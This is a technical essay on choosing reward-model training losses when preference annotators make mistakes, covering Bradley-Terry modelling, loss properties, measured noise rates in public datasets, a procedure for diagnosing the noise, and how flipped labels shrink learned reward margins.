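# Label noise, convex losses and reward models: choosing a training loss when annotators make mistakes

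## Reward models, surrogate losses and what it means to amplify an error

A reward model gives each response a numerical score and is trained to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Developers of large language models train reward models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. They then train the language model itself, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

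Some of the annotators' picks are wrong. Annotators follow instructions and work under time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. Two reasonable annotators may also disagree about the same pair. Annotators are often language models, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which also describes preference data as noisy.

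Training a reward model on such data requires choosing a loss, the function of the model's errors that training tries to minimize. The usual choice is convex and proper, terms defined below. Classification theory gives some reason to worry about convex losses when labels are wrong. The practical question is whether this worry should change the choice, and in particular whether a convex proper loss amplifies, reproduces or dampens the annotators' errors.

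### From a comparison to a loss

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response labelled as preferred, and the other response. To get from such records to numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

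P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of zero gives one half, and large positive differences give probabilities close to one. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities.

Training then maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. Let z be the reward margin, the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus that of the other. The loss for one record is the logistic loss, −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) still uses it.

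Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the annotator picked A, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the margin is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70. The size of the training step depends on the slope of the loss. For the logistic loss at margin z, the absolute value of the slope is σ(−z), which is 0.18 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.82 for the label that contradicts it.

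Suppose a hundred annotators compare A with B and eighty pick A. The average loss, as a function of the difference d = r(A) − r(B), is 0.8 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^d). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, at d = log 4 ≈ 1.39. So with enough labels, the reward difference encodes the share of annotators who prefer A.

Nobody collects a hundred labels per pair for a reward model. A response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. A reward model has to estimate the share of annotators who would prefer each response from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, so training it is a logistic regression that uses a neural network.

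Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model need not get the probabilities right, because putting the candidate responses in the correct order is enough to pick the best one. This allows a much wider choice of losses, since some preserve the order but not the probabilities. However, the order is not enough when a developer trains a policy with a penalty for moving away from the base model, because the size of the reward differences then determines how far the policy moves.

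### Reward modelling as binary classification

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how reward modelling can be treated as ordinary binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, and the label is +1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The classifier's score is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and its prediction is the sign of that score. Unlike in a general classifier, swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the score.

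Developers would ideally minimise the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The 0-1 loss counts these pairs by assigning 1 when the margin z is negative and 0 when it is positive. Because this loss is flat everywhere except at the jump, its slope gives training no direction. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth or convex function of the margin. The logistic loss is one of many surrogates, and treating the task as classification gives no particular reason to choose it over the others.

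*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward of a response y with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the policy's probability for y, π_ref(y) is the base model's and β is a scaling constant. The margin is then the difference between two of these terms, and the same losses apply to it. Tang and colleagues show that the logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives the SLiC method and the squared loss gives the IPO method.

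### What the properties of a loss mean

A loss is *convex* in the margin if a straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. If the reward is a linear function of the model's parameters, convexity guarantees that training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a global one. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because their rewards are not linear in their weights. In any model, though, a decreasing convex loss never gets less steep as the margin becomes more negative, so its slope with respect to the margin is at least as steep for a label that strongly contradicts the model as for one that mildly contradicts it.

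Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, define a loss as proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and as strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher expected loss. The log loss, −log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, and the squared error of that probability are both strictly proper.

A reward model outputs a reward difference, so something must turn the difference into a probability before properness can apply. That function is the *link*. (Reid and Williamson call it the inverse link, and keep "link" for the opposite direction.) In the Bradley-Terry model the link is σ. For a smooth loss φ of the margin, Reid and Williamson prove that only one link can make it proper:

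probability = φ′(−d) / (φ′(−d) + φ′(d)),

where φ′ is the slope and d the reward difference. The logistic loss gives back σ(d). The exponential loss e^(−z) gives σ(2d), so someone who reads its rewards through the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gets probabilities that are too close to one half.

Convexity depends on the loss and the link together, and for that reason it can part company with properness. The squared error shows how. Let η be the predicted probability of the recorded label, so that the loss is (1 − η)². With the linear link η = (1 + z)/2, the loss is (1 − z)²/4, a parabola and therefore convex. With the logistic link η = σ(z), the same loss becomes 1/(1 + e^z)², which levels off at 1 for very negative margins and is not convex. Both versions are proper, and both have their minimum at the true probability. (The second is known as the Savage loss. Tang and colleagues list it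 among convex losses, which must be a slip, since a bounded function on the whole line cannot be convex unless it is constant.)

Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012) conclude in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* that, in general, the proper loss controls the statistical properties, while the link is essentially a parametrisation that can make a non-convex loss convex and easier to minimise. For preference optimisation, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *DPO Unchained* that for any strictly monotone loss function and any strictly increasing link there is a strictly proper loss that connects the two, so the loss need not be convex.

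However, their theorem does not guarantee that training a reward model with the given function will recover probabilities. The theorem matches that function to the penalty for one of the two possible labels, and the penalty for the other then follows from properness. Reward-model training instead applies the same function of the margin whichever response won. For example, the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) meets the theorem's condition, but minimising it on preference data does not recover probabilities.

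Someone who only needs the order can use a weaker property than properness. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if its unrestricted minimiser always has the sign of the more probable label. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its slope there is negative. "Unrestricted" means that the model can represent any reward function. In a more limited model, a calibrated loss may still get the sign wrong.

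The last property is *symmetry*, which means that the loss's values at z and −z add up to a constant. This condition protects the comparison between reward models against random flips. The term has several meanings in the literature, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes. Reid and Williamson use it for a loss that treats the two labels alike. The log loss is symmetric in their sense but not in the one used here.

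*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies seven common losses by these properties. The table follows that classification and adds the link where one exists.

| Loss | Formula | Convex | Symmetric | Probabilities recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | yes | no | yes, as σ(d) |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | yes | no | yes, as σ(2d) |
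| Squared | (z − 1)² | yes | no | yes, as (1 + d)/2 for d between −1 and 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | yes | no | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | yes | yes | no |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, 1/2 − z/2)) | no | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | no | yes | no |

All seven are classification-calibrated, though the unhinged loss requires bounded scores. It is the only convex loss that is symmetric, and it has no lower bound, so training could keep reducing it by inflating the rewards. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) therefore confines scores to a range from −B to B. The best score is then B or −B, whichever has the sign of the more probable label.

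The "no" in the last column follows from the link formula. A smooth symmetric loss has the same slope at d and at −d, so the formula returns one half for every reward difference. If the model is flexible enough, the sigmoid loss drives a pair on which 51% of annotators agree as far apart as a pair on which 99% agree. The hinge loss has a similar problem, because its slope is constant between −1 and 1 and the formula returns one half for every difference in that range.

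### Kinds of wrong label

A label that goes against the majority need not be a mistake. If 80% of careful annotators prefer A, one label in five will favour B even if nobody makes a mistake. The share of such labels can be large. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry model differed from the labels the same rewards would have produced without randomness.

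It helps to keep two probabilities apart. Let p be the probability that a response is preferred before any label errors, and q the probability after them. The flip rate ρ is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the correct one, meaning the one that a careful comparison would have produced. If ρ does not depend on which response the careful comparison favours, then

q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p).

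With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, q is 0.74. A pair with 74% agreement and no errors has the same q, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the dataset, which gives evidence only about q.

A strictly proper loss has its minimum at q because q is the true probability of the observed labels. Reid and Williamson conclude that convex proper losses are not robust to random flips, in the sense that the flips change the probability estimate. An evenly split pair is the exception, because q equals p there. They add that strictly proper losses that are not convex have the same defect. Giving up convexity alone therefore does not correct the probability estimate.

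How much harm the flips do depends largely on what determines them.

*Symmetric noise* flips the label of every pair with the same probability. Accidental clicks come close to this. The term describes the annotators' errors and is unrelated to whether a loss is symmetric.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the flip rate depends only on the correct label. In a comparison the label is "first" or "second", so the natural example is an annotator who tends to favour one position. Such an annotator might err 4% of the time when the first response is better and 20% of the time when the second is. If the order on the screen is random, every pair has the average flip rate, 12%, and the noise is in effect symmetric. Nishimori and colleagues derive an equivalence of this kind for any score that changes sign when the responses are swapped, as a reward difference does.

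*Instance-dependent noise* has a flip rate that varies with the pair. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators mislabel a pair more often when the two responses are close in quality, with accuracy rising from one half towards one as the gap widens. This seems more realistic than a constant flip rate, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend to it.

*Systematic error* is the special case in which annotators share a mistake that can be predicted from a feature of the responses, such as length or agreement with the user. One of the examples that Nishimori and colleagues give of class-conditional noise is actually systematic error: annotators who favour responses from GPT-4 over those from an older model regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of the responses cannot remove this bias, because annotators favour the GPT-4 response in either position. Systematic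 error can also move q across 0.5. If 60% of careful annotators would prefer A, but a shared bias flips 70% of the labels on that pair, q is 0.46, and a reward model trained with any calibrated loss in the table will learn to score B above A.

### Four meanings of "amplify"

The claim that a loss amplifies annotator error can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

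In the simplest sense, a reward model amplifies annotators' errors when its error rate is higher than theirs. If annotators flip 10% of labels, for example, the trained model amplifies the error if it puts more than 10% of new pairs in the wrong order. The most extreme known case is a construction by Long and Servedio in which any flip rate above zero can make a model trained with a convex loss no more accurate than a coin flip. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) trace this failure to the linear model class.

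Ordinary cases are harder to read. Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win, and flipped a share of the labels at random. These are their results for the logistic loss, restated as error rates:

| Labels flipped | Test pairs wrongly ordered | Increase over no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.2% | – |
| 10% | 19.2% | 9.0 points |
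| 20% | 26.1% | 15.9 points |
| 30% | 33.8% | 23.6 points |
| 40% | 41.7% | 31.5 points |

The total error exceeds the flip rate in every row, but the model misordered a tenth of the pairs even with no flips. The error that the flips added is smaller than the flip rate in every row, so by that measure the logistic loss dampened the noise somewhat. Anyone who reports amplification by comparing error with the flip rate should say which baseline they subtracted, if any.

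Another complaint is that one wrong label has a larger effect on the gradient than one right label. For the logistic loss, this is true whenever the model orders the pair correctly. In the worked pair above, the slope was 0.82 for the label that contradicted the model and 0.18 for the label that agreed with it, a ratio of about 4.5. At the same margin, the ratio would be 20 for the exponential loss and exactly 1 for the sigmoid loss. DPO inherits the effect, and *Direct Preference Optimization* presents it as an advantage because the gradient puts more weight on examples where the implied reward is wrong.

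Whether the unequal pull helps depends on whether the label is correct. It also makes the model's probabilities match the proportions of the labels. When eight labels in ten favour A, training settles at a probability of 0.8 for A, where each of the eight pulls with a force of 0.2 and each of the other two with a force of 0.8, so both sides total 1.6. With a loss that pulls equally on every label, the two sides never balance and the majority wins outright. A strong pull from a single wrong label therefore does not prove that the reward model ends up with the wrong order.

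A large network can also memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, instead of learning the pattern that the labels share. This is easy with preference data, because most responses appear in only one comparison and no second label contradicts a mistaken one. The logistic loss also encourages memorisation, because it never reaches zero. Tang and colleagues note that when a model can separate all the preferred responses from the others, this loss keeps pushing the margins towards infinity.

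The networks in the digit experiment probably memorised some of the flipped labels. Random flips at a rate below one half do not change which response is more probable, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data should still have ranked the responses in the same order. The networks must have lost accuracy because of limited data and how they were trained, but the experiment does not separate the effect of memorised labels from sampling error.

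Finally, an error may be amplified after the reward model is trained. The standard RLHF objective maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to e^(κr), where r is the reward and κ, the optimisation strength, is the inverse of the penalty's weight. An error of 0.5 in favour of one response multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by 1.6 when κ is 1 and by 148 when κ is 10, although the reward model and its accuracy on held-out comparisons are the same in both cases.

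## Finding out what kind of mistakes the annotators make

A preference dataset gives evidence only about q, which already includes the label errors. To separate the errors from real preferences, a developer needs more than the usual one label per pair. Published noise rates give a first idea of what to expect, but researchers have measured them against very different standards.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

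An older estimate of the noise in crowd workers' preferences is 19 to 37%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, attribute it to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The range appears to come from two agreement rates in the 2023 paper. Two people comparing the same chatbot answers agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% of the time when ties counted. However, these people were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues treat as experts, and none were crowd workers. The range therefore describes how often two skilled people disagreed, not how often a crowd worker was wrong.

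Ties can explain much of the upper end. If one person calls a pair a tie and another prefers A, they disagree without giving opposite verdicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

Even without ties, a disagreement rate has to be converted into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and two annotators each err independently with probability ρ. They disagree when exactly one errs, which happens with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies an error rate of about 11%.

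Both assumptions can fail. Annotators may disagree because they want different things, not because either made a mistake, and the formula then overstates their error. It understates their error when they share a misconception and agree on the wrong label.

Differences in taste are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read a sample of these pairs to find the causes. The amount of detail in the responses contributed to the disagreement in 38% and 44% of the cases, and errors in the responses did so in 14% and 24%.

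Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for mislabelling in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic. They scored the dataset with eight strong reward models and asked three people to relabel 160 of the pairs. Where all eight reward models and most of the relabellers contradicted the original label, 64% were plain mislabels. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred the response that suggested asking the dog to the one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

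Only 2% of the pairs on which the three relabellers disagreed were plain mislabels. Most disagreements arose because the relabellers had different criteria, differed in how strictly they applied them, or were judging a question with no objective answer. Looking for mistakes by searching for disagreement will therefore turn up mostly matters of taste.

Cleaning rules based on agreement have the same weakness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five labels per pair, set aside outlying labels and dropped disputed pairs. This raised weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the dropped pairs were probably mislabelled, but many may have contained two responses of similar quality. The filter would also have kept any pair that all its annotators mislabelled in the same way.

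### Six noise rates for one dataset

Which labels in HH-RLHF count as mistakes depends heavily on the reference standard. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on this dataset still contradicted 26% of the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, which flags labels to which a model assigns low probability. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 crowd workers to compare pairs from the dataset again.

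| What contradicts the label | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| All eight reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | 7.1% |
| At least five of the eight (Yeh and colleagues) | 25.8% |
| A reward model trained partly on these labels (Revel and colleagues) | 26% |
| The researchers who built the dataset (cited by Wu) | about 37% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |
| New crowd workers (Wu) | 43.9% |

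None of these figures is the flip rate. The first row counts only the labels that no reward model supports, so it probably misses many mistakes. The last row includes the new crowd workers' errors as well as those in the original labels. Wu infers from the 37% that 10 to 15% of the labels are noise, but the formula above gives about 24%. The lower estimate could still be right if much of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

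The Cleanlab figure is probably too high. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, twice the number of comparisons, so they seem to have treated each response separately. The better of two bad responses would then have a favourable label, which looks wrong when that response is judged alone.

Their estimates for other datasets vary even more: 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 47.8% for SHP. If nearly half of SHP's labels were wrong, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences. It seems more likely that the model used to make the estimate could not predict SHP's labels.

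When two models both disagree with a label, that is somewhat better evidence that the label is wrong. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Many of the labels that both models disagreed with may well be mistakes, although two language models can share a bias.

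A single AI judge is a poor reference standard. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* relabelled 155,577 human comparisons with a language model, and the model's label matched the human's 68% of the time. We can't tell from this which of the two was wrong in the other 32%.

### Errors against experts and known answers

Expert labels come closer to measuring error. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. Its developers sampled 160 of these comparisons and asked graduate students to label them too, checking facts with a search engine. Each label took three to five minutes.

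| Comparison | Visitors agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

The developers put the gap between the two kinds of agreement at 5 to 10 points, and attribute it mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That range averages over two very different results, a gap of about 14 points in the first row and 1 point in the second. In the second row the experts often disagreed with each other, mostly because some prompts had no single correct answer, according to the developers.

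Some tasks have a known answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose between two answers after reading a debate between two AI models or talking to a single AI consultant. They chose wrongly 161 times out of 953, or 17%. The researchers read the transcripts to find out why. Selecting the wrong answer by accident contributed to only 3% of the errors with a consultant and 4% of those in debates, which is under 1% of all judgements. The most common cause of errors with a consultant was the judge's failure to extract the key evidence, which contributed to 74% of them.

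This task is harder than most preference labelling, so the 17% may not apply to other preference data. The small share of accidents matters more for choosing a loss, because accidents are the errors closest to symmetric noise.

Errors can outnumber correct labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels for the movements of a simulated robot hand with the true reward, and found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted that reward. A flip rate below one half is therefore an assumption to check, though neither dataset contains language.

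### How stable one person's choices are

Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few to establish this difference, and some changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

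It is at least plausible that annotators repeat their choices less often on close pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts this even without errors. Someone who prefers A with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 59% when p is about 0.71. A low retest rate on close pairs therefore doesn't prove that there is noise beyond the randomness p already describes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that 20 graduate students often contradicted themselves on hard pairs, including by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

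Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice, with a method that psychologists have used since 2005 to study "choice blindness". Each of the 50 crowd workers compared 20 pairs. After half of the choices, Wu showed the worker a single response on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, it was actually the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or whether this one had been A or B.

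Participants explicitly objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials. The other 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%). The 18 objections came from 11 participants.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, because the participants made their choices before the swap and nobody asked them to choose again. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, their reason fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have kept their preference and not read the new page closely. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to fit either response. The reason drew on the substituted response in only 21% of the swapped trials, which are the best evidence that people will justify a choice they never made.

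The experiment does show that a written reason is weak evidence for a label. It also suggests that annotators asked to confirm their choices would miss most recording errors, such as a software fault that switched the two responses.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for instability in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent when one annotator's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of the eligible pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

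Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

Part of this has simpler explanations. Random scores pull the average for a very harmful prompt down towards the middle of the scale, and an annotator who gives almost everything 100 has little chance to be inconsistent. Removing any large group of annotators also changes some close votes, so the 18.6% figure needs to be compared with the result of removing the same number at random. We also can't tell from a changed majority which verdict was right.

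They found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot use these traits to screen for consistency and has to measure it.

### Mistakes that annotators share

A preference for long responses is the most familiar suspected bias. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this bias to be general, but in their own data individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A preference for length can therefore be a shared bias in one dataset and a difference in taste in another. To tell them apart, a developer can check whether experts also prefer the longer response when it adds nothing useful.

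Agreement with the user can also sway annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The evidence on confidence is weaker. The closest result is from the experiment with AI consultants, where in 14% of the errors the judge went along with an incorrect consultant despite having no plausible evidence.

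Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or distress changes what annotators reward. If many annotators work under the same conditions and shift in the same direction, collecting more labels will not cancel the effect. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking.

The order of the responses can also affect which one annotators prefer. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the imbalance does not prove a position bias.

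AI judges have clearer biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed them each pair of responses in both orders. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Most of the judges tested for self-preference also favoured responses from their own or related models, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

### A procedure for diagnosing the noise

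A developer can distinguish most of these cases with a few hundred pairs, chosen at random before any cleaning. Even if the main dataset forces a choice, the annotators should be able to answer "tie" and "both are bad" on this sample, so that indifference isn't mistaken for inconsistency.

At least three annotators should judge each pair, and each annotator should see some pairs again several days later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a useful example, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were. They saw repeated pairs after a delay and in reverse order, along with pairs of identical responses as an attention check. No annotator's repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was much lower, at 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.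 When annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards.

**Swap the order.** The useful number is not how often the choice changes but which position wins when it does. Take the annotator from the previous section who errs 4% of the time when the first response is better and 20% when the second is. Compare this person with one who errs 12% of the time in either position:

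| | Same response both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of 4% and 20% | 77.6% | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| Errors of 12% and 12% | 78.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The two annotators are almost equally consistent, but only the first has a position bias. For the first annotator, the last two columns differ by 16 points, which equals the difference between that annotator's two error rates.

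**Get expert labels.** At least two experts should judge each pair independently, with time to check facts, because their disagreement shows how far to trust them. If experts err with probability ε and disagree with annotators at a rate D, the annotators' error rate is

ρ = (D − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This calculation again assumes independent errors and a correct answer for every pair. If we estimate ε from the experts' disagreement, the Chatbot Arena figures imply that visitors err about 22% of the time in the comparison with Llama-2-13B and 13% in the one with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Pairs that experts consider matters of taste should be left out of the calculation and reported separately.

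Breaking the error rate down by slice can show what kind of mistakes the annotators make. Useful slices include the difference in length between the two responses, whether one agrees with the user, how confident it sounds, the topic, and how long the annotator had been working. Experts should also rate how close in quality the responses in each pair are. A reward model trained on the same labels is unsuitable for this because it may have learned the annotators' mistakes. Each slice needs enough pairs for a precise estimate. With a true error rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for 400 pairs but 10 points for 50.

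**Break it down by annotator.** Someone who has misread the instructions may choose the worse response almost every time. This person will look perfectly reliable on repeated pairs, and only a comparison with experts or other annotators will reveal the problem. Chatbot Arena's developers tested for unusual visitors by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same models. At the stricter of two settings, 13 of the 14 visitors they flagged were truly anomalous, but they missed 12 others. Once a developer has found an inverted annotator, reversing that person's labels may be better than discarding them. (Models that estimate each annotator's reliability automate this step.)

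*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation in each. The following patterns matter most when choosing a loss.

| Pattern | What the checks find | Noise model |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Annotators contradict themselves about equally often in every slice and favour neither position | Symmetric |
| Position bias | On swapped pairs, one position wins both times much more often than the other | Class-conditional, but symmetric on average if the display order is random |
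| Errors on close pairs | Annotators contradict experts more often as the gap in quality narrows, while experts still agree with each other | Instance-dependent, usually with a flip rate below one half |
| Inverted annotators | A few people contradict experts on most pairs but repeat their own choices | Annotator-dependent; looks symmetric in the pooled data if pairs are assigned at random |
| Shared misconceptions | Annotators agree with each other but contradict experts on pairs with a particular feature | Systematic error, possibly with a flip rate above one half |
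| Differences in taste | Annotators repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, and experts disagree too | No label error; the disagreement belongs in p |

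## What the logistic loss learns from flipped labels with unlimited data

Random slips are the simplest kind of annotator error, and with unlimited data we can work out exactly how they affect training with the logistic loss. The result is mostly reassuring for a single pair of responses, but less so for a reward model that has to score many responses at once.

### One pair of responses

Collecting the terms in p, the formula for the noisy preference probability becomes

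q = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½), so random flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor. When ρ is below one half, 1 − 2ρ is positive, so q stays on the same side of one half as p and the more probable label remains the more probable one. At ρ = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ the less probable label becomes the more probable one.

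The predictions that minimise a classification-calibrated loss depend only on which label is more probable. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* uses this to prove that minimising any such loss over all possible scoring functions gives a classifier that is as accurate when trained on randomly flipped labels as on clean ones. The proof doesn't depend on whether the loss is convex, so it covers the logistic loss. But richer models need more data, and the guarantee can fail badly for a restricted model, such as a linear one.

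The size of the margin does change. The logistic loss has its minimum where σ(d) = q, so a pair with a true reward difference of t gets the difference

d = log(q / (1 − q)) = log[((1 − ρ)e^t + ρ) / (ρe^t + 1 − ρ)].

| True difference | p | q at 10% flips | Learned difference at 10% flips | Learned difference at 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
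| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 2.19 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Flipped labels multiply very small differences by about 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.8 at a 10% flip rate. Larger differences shrink proportionally more because q cannot exceed 1 − ρ. At a 10% flip rate, the learned difference stays below log 9, about 2.20, however much better one response is. True differences of 6 and 7 produce learned differences only about 0.01 apart.

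For a single pair, the annotators' errors distort the probability learned with the logistic loss but don't change which response ranks higher. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage by including the chance of a flip in the likelihood.

### When the error rate depends on position

Under class-conditional noise there are two flip rates. Let ρ₁ be the rate when the first response is better and ρ₂ the rate when the second is. If p and q now refer to the first response,

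q = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₂(1 − p) = ρ₂ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)p.

Provided that ρ₁ + ρ₂ is below 1, q exceeds one half when

p > (½ − ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂).

With equal flip rates, the threshold is one half. For the annotator from the earlier sections (ρ₁ = 0.04, ρ₂ = 0.20), it is 0.30 / 0.76, or about 0.39. If 45% of careful judgements favour the first response, 54% of this annotator's labels will still favour it. Unlimited data will not help, because most of the labels will favour the wrong response.

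Random display order solves this problem, because it averages the two rates for every pair and returns the threshold to one half.

The order of the responses has to be random when the annotator sees the pair. Shuffling them afterwards has no effect on a reward model, because a swap reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference. The equivalence with symmetric noise that Nishimori and colleagues prove holds for the average loss after such a shuffle, not for each pair. In their illustration, the noise flips no labels when the first response is better and half of them when the second is. The second response is better in a fifth of the pairs, so the average flip rate is 10%, but half the labels on that fifth are still wrong after the shuffle.

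### Four responses and three comparisons

So far the loss could set the score of each pair freely. A reward model gives A, B and Z one reward each, so the difference between A and Z must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and Z. True Bradley-Terry preferences meet this requirement, but the shrunken differences in the table above do not. Two differences of 3 shrink to 1.83 each, or 3.67 in total, while a single difference of 6 shrinks to 2.18.

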